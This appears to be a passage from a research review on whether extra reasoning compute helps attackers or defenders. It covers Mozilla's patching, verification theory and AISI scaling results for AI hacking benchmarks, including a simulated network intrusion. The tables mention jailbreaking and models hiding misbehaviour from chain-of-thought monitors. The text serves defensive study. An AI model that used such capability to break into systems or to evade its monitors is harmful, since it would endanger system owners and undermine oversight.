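Antipov reports that Mozilla has responded by moving to weekly releases and keeping some tests secret until the fix is out. It also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. Taking over Firefox usually requires one flaw to run code inside a page and another to escape the sandbox, so an attacker who learns of one from a fix would still have to find the other.

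Open-source projects have a harder problem, because they do much of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into an exploit before the project releases a fix. But patching quickly also carries risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes a run of outages in November 2026, at organisations including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, that suggested rushed patches were breaking systems.

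### A finite stock of flaws

If Mozilla is right that defects are finite, a defender who keeps searching should eventually run short of flaws to fix. Part of Linux shows early signs of this. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), a lead developer of eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, said fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds, who leads kernel development, thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

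Counts of published flaws are poor evidence either way. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that companies do not have to publish an identifier for every flaw they find internally. Firefox recently began separately listing some flaws that it used to group together, which raises its count without making the browser less secure.

New code also adds new flaws. If each release adds ten and both sides find 90% of them, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days per release. If developers use AI to write more code and each release adds 30, the attacker has 2.7, slightly more than the 2.5 at the worst point with ten. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could become more complex as fast as models get better at finding them, or faster.

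### Paying for the search

Defenders of a shared product benefit from economies of scale. Mozilla can fix a flaw once and protect some 200 million users, which partly answers Withers's point that defenders have to cover far more ground than attackers. A company with its own custom software can't spread the cost of a fix over many users in this way.

Fixing flaws is a considerable burden even for Mozilla. Security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free access to their models, so that figure leaves out what the search would normally cost. Few organisations could match Bank of America, which brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler.

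*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to organisations that lag in security. If such an organisation finds 10% of its flaws while attackers find 90%, the attackers have 8.1 zero-days for every ten flaws. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a browser safer and a neglected hospital system less safe.

### What the view predicts

If longer thinking helps models apply their rules, unfamiliar attacks should succeed less often when the same model has more time to think, and the improvement should be largest where the rules are clear. If readable reasoning helps overseers, a monitor should catch more misbehaviour when it sees the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions, and this advantage should persist as the reasoning gets longer.

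Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that if an attacker and a defender use the same AI model and both token budgets grow, the attacker should at first find more flaws that the defender has left open, and later fewer. With slower patching, the number of these flaws found should peak at higher budgets or never fall. Outside the laboratory, attackers should rely less on zero-days in well-maintained software and more on published flaws that users have not yet patched.

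This prediction does not require extra reasoning to improve defence more than attack. In the simplest version, both sides have the same q throughout, and the balance still shifts from attackers to defenders. Defenders could therefore eventually gain the advantage even if exploit-finding improves steeply with extra reasoning, because they can use the same skill to find and fix flaws.

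## The view that feedback decides which tasks gain

Some researchers think extra reasoning helps a lot when a model can get feedback on whether an attempt has worked, and little when it can't. If they are right, extra reasoning favors neither hostile nor benign uses. For example, an intruder and a software company looking for flaws in the same program do much the same work, and either can run a suspected exploit to see whether it succeeds.

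AISI suggests this pattern in its work on test-time compute. It finds that more compute helps most when an agent can test what it has done, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. AISI still lists where extra compute reliably helps, and why, as an open question.

### Producing answers and checking them

The view relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it may take an hour. Language models show a similar difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds:

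- A computational gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but little work to check, as with Sudoku and many programs.
- A factual gap exists when a model recognises a fact that it cannot recall unprompted.
- An aesthetic gap exists when a model prefers writing that is better than its own but cannot match it.

Extra reasoning can help directly with computational problems, because the model can keep proposing solutions and testing them. Aesthetic quality has no objective test, so extra reasoning gives the model more drafts but no dependable way to choose among them.

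The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* makes the related claim that AI systems are easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. According to the essay, verification works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a check takes seconds. It also helps if many checks can run at once and if the results closely track quality and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

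Developers may have trained models most heavily on tasks with good checkers, and that training could itself make the scaling curves steeper, apart from any effect of feedback at inference time. If so, giving a model a checker for an unfamiliar task might help it much less than the curves for mathematics and programming suggest.

### Perfect, imperfect and missing checkers

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.1 of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. If a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the model can keep trying until an answer passes. Its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the retry formula. Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this ideal because they accept a formal proof only if every step is valid.

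Without a checker, the model may well produce the right answer among a hundred candidates, but it cannot identify it. If it picks at random, its chance of success stays at 10%. Choosing the most common answer works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because agreement then acts as a weak checker. If the model keeps making the same mistake, though, the most common answer will be wrong.

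Most real checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose one accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 10 are right and 9 of those pass, while 90 are wrong and 9 of those pass too. Half of what the checker accepts is therefore wrong, however many answers the model draws. If the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

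pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table shows the chance that the model submits a right answer. With either kind of checker, the model submits the first answer that passes, or nothing if none passes.

| Answers drawn | Perfect checker | Imperfect checker | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

Accepting wrong answers lowers the ceiling far more than rejecting right ones. If the imperfect checker accepted every right answer, the ceiling would rise only from 50% to 53%. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 91%. The model can try again when the checker rejects a right answer, but accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

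The ceiling also depends on the model's skill. With the same imperfect checker, a model that is right 1% of the time can reach only 8%, while one that is right half the time can reach 90%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each short task, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed the standard tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed only the standard tests. One program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

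Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. False passes also became more common as attempts increased, because the models solved the easy tasks early and were left with the hard ones. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for the four models shown was to stop after five attempts or fewer.

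The harm done when a checker accepts a wrong answer may matter more than who the user is. Suppose half of all accepted answers are wrong and a right answer is worth 1. Someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer gains 0.5 on average from each accepted answer, while someone who loses 4 from a wrong answer ends up 1.5 worse off on average. An attacker testing exploits on a private copy of a program is usually like the first person, and a doctor choosing a treatment may be like the second. Extra attempts screened by the same fallible checker can therefore be worthwhile for the attacker and harmful for the doctor.

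*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that accurate checkers are rare in practice, since software tests can miss unusual cases and mathematics checkers often recognise only some of the valid answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies programming with checkers ranging from one that accepts everything to a full set of public and private tests. Artificial checkers in between reject about a quarter, half or three quarters of wrong programs. Even with the strictest of these artificial checkers, a model that is right 10% of the time would reach at most about 31% accuracy.

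Even a few good tests can be enough to find a correct program when the model often writes one. In the programming experiment by Yang and colleagues, at least one of the three candidates was correct in 457 of 500 cases, and testing them on the public examples identified a correct one in all but four of those 457. A model judge had 77 fewer successes, mostly because it sometimes returned no choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 of the 77.

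### Models that check themselves

A model can also check its own work without outside help, with mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the ones the model assigns the highest probability. On mathematics and science questions, keeping more partial answers left accuracy flat or lowered it.

Revising an answer can do harm as well as good. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

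(1 − p)r − pd.

A model that gets 80% of answers right gains nothing from revising them if it fixes a fifth of its wrong answers and spoils a twentieth of its right ones. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 office-style tasks when it reviewed its work after every two steps, compared with 78 without the reviews. Actions in these tasks change the apps' data, so the model cannot simply discard a bad attempt and start again.

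A model can get more feedback in mathematics, because it can check an argument step by step. *TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes several solutions in parallel, checks each one several times and carries useful findings into the next round. Without access to an answer key, the system raised the score of Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, from 64.9% to 77.2% on olympiad-style problems.

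Extra reasoning can also improve the checker. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), more thinking raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging individual steps in mathematical solutions from 61 to 75 out of 100. Sampling many quick verdicts from a smaller model had little effect. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation does help, as do finer scoring and separate criteria, on tasks that include medical decisions. If longer thinking halved the share of wrong answers that the imperfect checker accepts, its ceiling would rise from 50% to 67%.

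Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that machine checking, now common for proofs and code, will spread to all other knowledge work. If it does, tasks that gain little from extra reasoning today could gain much more.

### Questions that depend on knowledge

Feedback matters least when a model doesn't know the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. The models had to answer from memory, and the study varied how long each one reasoned.

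Most models gained little or nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, yet its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on questions that combine several facts, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on simple factual questions when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut reasoning short.

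Longer thinking often produced more false answers. On one test, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, its reasoning first gave 2005 as "maybe" the year a researcher received an honour, then added invented supporting details and treated the wrong date as fairly certain. Errors fell in a few models, mostly because those models declined more questions.

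Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the lack of improvement. A person's birthday can't be worked out from general principles, so any information a model has about it must come from training. More thinking can't add to that information, but it can help the model retrieve or combine facts, which may explain the early gains on questions that involve several facts.

Davidson and colleagues found much the same in the newer GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. At low effort, GPT 5.4 recalled the final scores of basketball games from around 2013 only half the time, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or overall accuracy at checking, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept a statement whether or not it was true.

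These results apply only to reasoning without tools. A model that can search the web or read a patient's records can get information it lacks, so reasoning could help more in medical work with such tools than on closed-book tests.

### Adding feedback to the same task

The most direct test is to change the feedback while keeping the task the same. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one condition the models learned only that their answer had been saved, and in the other they learned whether it was correct. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Much of this gain came from trying many short answers, so it may come more from ruling out guesses than from deeper reasoning.

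The benefit was smaller but still significant on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and was not significant on the other three benchmarks. One of those, HealthBench, tests medical advice, and the models received a score after every submission. If feedback were all that mattered, those scores should have helped. But a score doesn't identify which fact a model has missed or supply knowledge it lacks.

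The HealthBench results also provide some evidence for the view. The researchers normally counted each model's best submission. When they counted the first or last one instead, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

The experiment did not include the hostile tasks that matter most to this question. AISI ran its hacking tests only with feedback, so we can't tell from them how much smaller the gains would be without it. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how much models have trained on similar problems, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about feedback.

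### Ranking the tasks by feedback

Feedback is most useful when it arrives quickly and is usually right. Feedback here means only what the model sees while it works, not grades that researchers assign afterwards. The following order, from best feedback to worst, is a rough judgement based on how each task works.

| Task | What the model can check | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Seconds to minutes | The formal statement may not match the intended problem |
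| Exploit-finding on a private copy | Whether the exploit works | Seconds to minutes | The real target may differ from the copy |
| Programming | Whether the code passes its tests | Seconds to minutes | Tests miss unusual inputs |
| Finding jailbreaks | The target model's reply | Seconds | A harmful-looking reply may be useless |
| Patching | Whether a known exploit now fails and the program still works | Minutes | Related flaws may remain |
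| Poker | Chips won or lost | Minutes | Luck can reward bad decisions |
| Negotiation | The other side's offers and the final deal | Minutes to months | The other side hides what it would have accepted |
| Persuasion | What people say or do afterwards | Minutes to months | People may agree without changing their minds |
| Monitoring | Investigations of flagged actions | Hours to months | Missed misbehaviour may never come to light |
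| Medical advice | What happens to the patient | Days to years | Patients recover or worsen for other reasons |

A task's rank can change with the setting. Without a proof checker, a model gets no outside feedback while working on mathematics, although it can still check its own steps. Exploit-finding drops several places when the attacker has to probe a live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defender. Monitoring moves up when developers plant examples of misbehaviour and tell the monitor which ones it missed.

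*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that people can also build checkers in advance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Some claims, however, take far longer to check than to make. In one of the essay's examples, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

An opponent can also make feedback misleading on purpose. A negotiator can bluff about the lowest price they would accept, and a defender can set up a decoy system that makes an intruder believe an attack has succeeded. Mathematics problems contain no such tricks, so quick feedback from an opponent may be less useful than equally quick feedback from a proof checker.

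### Whether this restates the attackers' case

Exploit-finding and jailbreaking are both near the top of the ranking, and in part of cybersecurity the feedback view leads to the same conclusion as the attackers' case. One working exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but showing that no flaw remains means proving something about every possible input, which engineers can do for only some programs. An attacker looking for one way in can therefore check success more reliably than a defender who wants to know that the whole system is safe.

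However, defenders can use the same checker to find flaws in their own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Many attacks also lack good feedback, and Withers notes that this is true of the separate steps of an intrusion. Persuasion and negotiation rank nearer the bottom, although the private-planning argument implies that extra reasoning should help a great deal with both.

The explanations also have different consequences for defenders. If attackers benefit because they have better checkers, defenders can build better checkers of their own, and delay or falsify the feedback that attackers receive. If reasoning improves attacking skills more than other skills for some more fundamental reason, such as the value of planning in private, attackers would keep much of their advantage despite these measures.

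### What the three views predict

The table compares what each view implies when the same model reasons for longer on tasks that are equally hard for it at the smallest budget.

| Task | Attackers gain most | Defenders gain most | Feedback decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-finding | Larger gains than in mathematics or programming | Large gains, which defenders eventually use to remove most flaws | Large gains, similar to those in other tasks with good checkers |
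| Mathematics and programming | Smaller gains than in exploit-finding | No distinctive prediction | Large gains with proof checkers or thorough tests |
| Medical advice | Smaller gains than in attack tasks | No distinctive prediction | Small gains, unless tools supply new information |
| Patching and investigating intrusions | Smaller gains than in breaking in | Large gains in protection if fixes reach users quickly | Larger gains for patches with good tests than for open-ended investigations |
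| Jailbreaking | Attackers improve faster than targets | Targets resist better, especially under clear rules | Attackers gain from quick, reliable replies, and targets gain where they can check requests against clear rules |
| Persuasion | Large gains from private planning | No distinctive prediction | Small gains, unless the model can test its arguments |
| Negotiation and poker | Larger gains than in tasks without an opponent | No distinctive prediction | Small gains in negotiation, and larger ones in poker if the model can simulate many hands |
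| Monitoring | Models that hide misbehaviour improve faster than monitors | Large gains when monitors can read the chain of thought | Small gains, unless monitors learn which cases they missed |

All three views allow for large gains in exploit-finding, so such gains do not favour any of them. The attackers' view requires exploit-finding to gain more than equally hard mathematics and programming tasks with equally good checkers, whereas on the feedback view the gains should be about the same.

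Persuasion and negotiation distinguish the attackers' view from the feedback view more clearly, because they involve an opponent but provide poor feedback. Jailbreaking and monitoring are better tests of the defenders' view, provided that researchers give both sides more time to think. If only the target or the monitor gets more time, its results may improve, but an attacker with the same extra time might have cancelled out the improvement.

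Researchers could also vary the feedback within a single task. For example, a model could look for exploits once with a program it can run and once with only the source code. If the gain depends on feedback, extra reasoning should help much less in the second case. If the gain stays large, the model must be improving in some way that does not depend on testing its attempts.

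## Exploit-finding compared with ordinary tasks

If extra reasoning favours attackers, exploit-finding should gain more from it than other work that a model can check just as easily. The most useful evidence so far comes from McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who plotted scaling curves for hacking, software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge under similar rules.

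### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On every task in five ordinary benchmarks, each model made five attempts with feedback on its answers and five without. The hacking results came from earlier AISI tests, in which ten models attempted a set of capture-the-flag tasks and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

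| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems by writing a program that returns the answer | 12 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | Completes technical jobs by typing commands into a computer | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs real software | 100 | 30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers very hard academic questions without tools | 100 | 5 million |
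| HealthBench | Gives medical advice without tools | 100 | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag | Breaks into a test system to retrieve a secret string | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carries out a 32-step attack on a simulated network | 1 | 100 million |

On the ordinary benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The agent framework summarised the run whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. An attempt ended when the model used up its budget or was told it had succeeded. It also ended early if a judge model rated the last three or more answers as equivalent.

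Each call to a model could use at most 16,000 tokens of thinking, whatever the total budget. A larger budget therefore allowed more actions and answers, but not longer thought before each one. So the curves for the ordinary benchmarks show the benefit of continuing to work on a task more than that of thinking longer at each step.

### Gains per tenfold

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the token cap with its score at the budget that earlier evaluations typically used. Dividing the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets puts the benchmarks on a common scale. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the budget rose from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, which is 78 times as much, or 1.89 tenfold steps. The average score rose by 11.87 points, so the gain per tenfold is

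11.87 / 1.89 ≈ 6.3 points.

The comparable figure for hacking is about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. It is based on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), in which about 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That fivefold increase is 0.70 of a tenfold step on a log scale.

| Benchmark | Budget range in tokens | Gain over the range, in points | Gain per tenfold | Gain per tenfold, runs with feedback only |
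|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Capture-the-flag | 10 million to 50 million | about 8 | about 11 | about 11 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.26 ± 0.99 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.32 ± 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

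Hacking gains about as much as mathematics and about two points more than TerminalBench, but far more than SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are both software benchmarks, yet the gain on TerminalBench is nine times as large. Whether hacking appears to gain unusually much therefore depends on which ordinary task it is compared with.

### Why the figures are only roughly comparable

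The token budgets cover different parts of each benchmark's curve. TerminalBench is the extreme case, because going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is only 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Scaling the result up to a full tenfold increase multiplies both the measured gain of 1.26 points and its margin of error by about seven, which makes the margin about ±7 points. The SWE-Bench Pro figure starts at 16 million tokens, after the models had made most of their gains.

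In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. These are probably relative increases, since the average score on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative rise of 23%. The software scores ended at about 66%, so a relative rise of 25% would be about 13 points. If so, performance on ordinary software tasks improved at least as much per tenfold increase in tokens between 1 million and 10 million as hacking performance did between 10 million and 50 million.

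Some of the figures depend on very few tasks. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 percentage points, and the whole gain is less than one and a half extra problems per model. In a set of 71 hacking tasks, 8% is about six tasks.

The 8% hacking figure also counts only tasks solved for the first time above 10 million tokens, whereas the other rows give the average score across all attempts. If models solved each of those tasks in only one attempt out of five, the average success rate would rise by 1.6 points, or 2.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens. But the 8% leaves out any improvement on tasks that models could already solve some of the time. To illustrate the possible effect on a safety test, AISI described a model that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which would be 18 points per tenfold increase.

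Differences in feedback are easier to adjust for. In the hacking runs, the model was always told when it had succeeded, so the last column of the table uses only the ordinary runs where it was also told. This restriction brings the Humanity's Last Exam result closer to the hacking result and makes little difference for the other ordinary tasks.

The models also differ in age. AISI's March tests used models released up to November 2025, while half of those in the main experiment came out later. Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, so the March figure may understate how much hacking would gain in models as new as those in the main experiment. Four models attempted both the ordinary benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks, and comparing each model's curves on the two would remove this problem.

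The slope of a curve also depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. Suppose 12 of a benchmark's 100 tasks need between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A model that solves every task once it has enough tokens will gain 12 points over that range. With 30 such tasks, the same model would gain 30 points. A hacking curve may therefore be steep only because many of the benchmark's tasks need a number of tokens within the range tested.

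### Which curves are still rising

Scores were still rising at the end of the token budget for all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and all six on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

The results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

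On this measure, hacking most resembles the ordinary computer work in TerminalBench. In both, the model runs long sequences of commands and can see the results. The two overlap somewhat, because TerminalBench also includes some security-related tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro results might look flat partly because most attempts ended before reaching the token cap, so raising it could not help them. Without feedback, 92% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 8% because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens.

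Other ordinary software tasks do benefit from very large token budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models have to recreate existing programs. With up to 1 billion tokens, a recent model got further than earlier ones could on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

HealthBench results also improve when the same compute is split across several attempts. With one long attempt, models gave an answer above a set quality threshold in 50% of cases. With ten shorter attempts, at least one answer passed the threshold in 78% of cases. This would help a patient only if someone could tell which answer was good, whereas a hacker can tell which attempt worked from the secret string.

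### The 32-step network attack

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while The Last Ones requires a model to plan and carry out a whole intrusion, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the intrusion would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network, and nobody is defending the network.

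No model AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded failures for models that could finish it. Of the five models in the June study, three were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off earlier, probably because the later steps were beyond it, and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most steps. Extra compute therefore helped most when the task was difficult for a model but within its reach.

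A better model can make as much difference as a larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 and the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April each completed it in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance.

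The June study had no ordinary task comparable in length to The Last Ones, so it cannot show whether extra compute helps more with long attacks than with long legitimate tasks. MirrorCode is the closest comparison, but AISI did not test it under the same rules.

### Task length and compute

AISI also measures hacking ability by time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range.

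In the first case, a budget 20 times as large made the horizon 7 times as long, so each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 4.5. In the second case, each tenfold increase multiplied it by about 4. Hacking ability therefore grows with compute, but less than proportionally.

The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and experts had timed few of those. The July estimate comes from a fitted curve that extends slightly beyond the tasks in that set. AISI also said in May that without its 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

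AISI compared hacking with software tasks directly by measuring how many tokens tasks of different lengths require. It used 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long AI models can work on their own. For each task, AISI found the fewest tokens any model used in a successful run and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need.

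In both sets, the number of tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time humans take, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A larger token budget therefore seems to make longer tasks solvable at a similar rate in both fields. The choice of benchmark tasks affects this comparison less, because it is based on how the number of tokens needed changes with task length, not on how many tasks of each length there are.

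However, it covers only tasks that some model solved, and individual tasks varied considerably around the trend. AISI also used a different set of models for hacking, 11 from April 2025 to April 2026, whereas METR's results came from 20 released between March 2023 and December 2025. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models and some that take people a long time are easy for them.

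### The cost of long attempts

AISI ran its March tests with Irregular. Older models' performance tended to level off early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

Even with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular limited its own tests to 1,000 turns, and some of the hardest cost nearly $100 per attempt.

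On difficult tasks, the average cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose. A very small budget is wasted because almost every attempt fails, while much of a very large one is spent on attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is pursuing an idea that cannot work. Both an attacker and a programmer whose model is stuck should therefore abandon an unpromising attempt at some point and start again.

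AISI did not assume that the March results would apply outside hacking. It noted that METR's findings suggested some software tasks might not keep improving at high token budgets. The later results on SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with this.

### Budget and agent design

Better software around a model can also help it find more exploits. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, tried to separate this effect from that of a larger budget. They collected 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source AI-agent projects and tested two agent systems that used the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex. One was OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex. The other was their own system, in which one agent looks for weaknesses in the code and another tests them on a running copy.

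| System | Token cap per task | Average tokens used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default budget | 40,000 | 29,500 | 38.4% |
| Codex, four times the budget | 160,000 | 92,000 | 45.8% |
| Codex, cap matched to AgentXploit | 108,000 on average | 76,000 | 46.3% |
| AgentXploit | Varies by task | 108,000 | 59.3% |

Quadrupling the token cap raised Codex's success rate by 7.4 points. That is about 12 points per tenfold increase in the cap, or 15 per tenfold increase in the tokens Codex actually used. Switching from Codex to AgentXploit under the same cap added 13 points. AgentXploit used more tokens (108,000 against 76,000), but at 15 points per tenfold increase, that difference would account for only about 2 of the 13 points.

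Some of the 7.4-point gain may have come from a change in instructions rather than the larger budget. In the runs with larger budgets, Liang and colleagues also told Codex to keep going until it succeeded or ran out of tokens. With the default settings, it had wrongly declared itself finished in 92 of 216 runs, and in 88 of those it still had tokens left.

Agents often give up early on exploit-finding. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working attack, with standard protections switched off. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average and succeeded on seven flaws. GPT-5.5 worked for 70 minutes on average and succeeded on 120, and Mythos Preview worked for 102 minutes on average and succeeded on 157. The models and agent frameworks differed, so the figures do not show that Opus 4.7 would have done better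 if it had continued.

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested what happens when an agent continues past the point where it would normally stop. They ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each task awards up to 16 points for increasingly serious levels of access. The models had up to 2,000 turns per task, but when left to themselves they nearly always stopped well before the limit.

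DeepSeek's average score rose from 3.1 to 4.9 and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4 when the researchers prompted the models to continue and summarised long runs. Most of the gain came early. DeepSeek added 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were attempts to stop.

Part of the problem was that the summaries sometimes described a kind of access as impossible when the model had merely failed to achieve it. Kang and colleagues changed the framework to label such conclusions as unproven and to restart from a summary whenever the model kept trying to stop. They tested these changes on the 21 flaws that a stronger model had already fully exploited.

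| Framework | DeepSeek, average score | DeepSeek, average cost per run | MiMo, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides when to stop | 3.5 | $0.21 | 4.1 |
| Model prompted to continue, with ordinary summaries | 6.0 | $3.36 | 6.4 |
| Model prompted to continue, with revised summaries | 6.7 | $2.82 | 7.6 |

Letting DeepSeek continue added about 2.4 points at 16 times the cost. The better summaries, a change to the framework's design, added another 0.7 points and lowered the cost by 16%.

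The repeated answers on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models give up early on programming tasks as well as on hacking. If researchers prompt a model to persist at finding exploits but not at programming, they could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a special effect of reasoning on hacking.

### Newer models

The number of tokens models need has fallen more for hacking than for ordinary tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared the oldest and newest models on tasks that every model could solve. They estimated that the newest needed only about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest on hacking tasks, compared with 61% on TerminalBench and 78% on SWE-Bench Pro.

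Newer models also gained more from each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose with added tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for hacking and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It shows how consistently the curves became steeper but doesn't measure the size of the increase.

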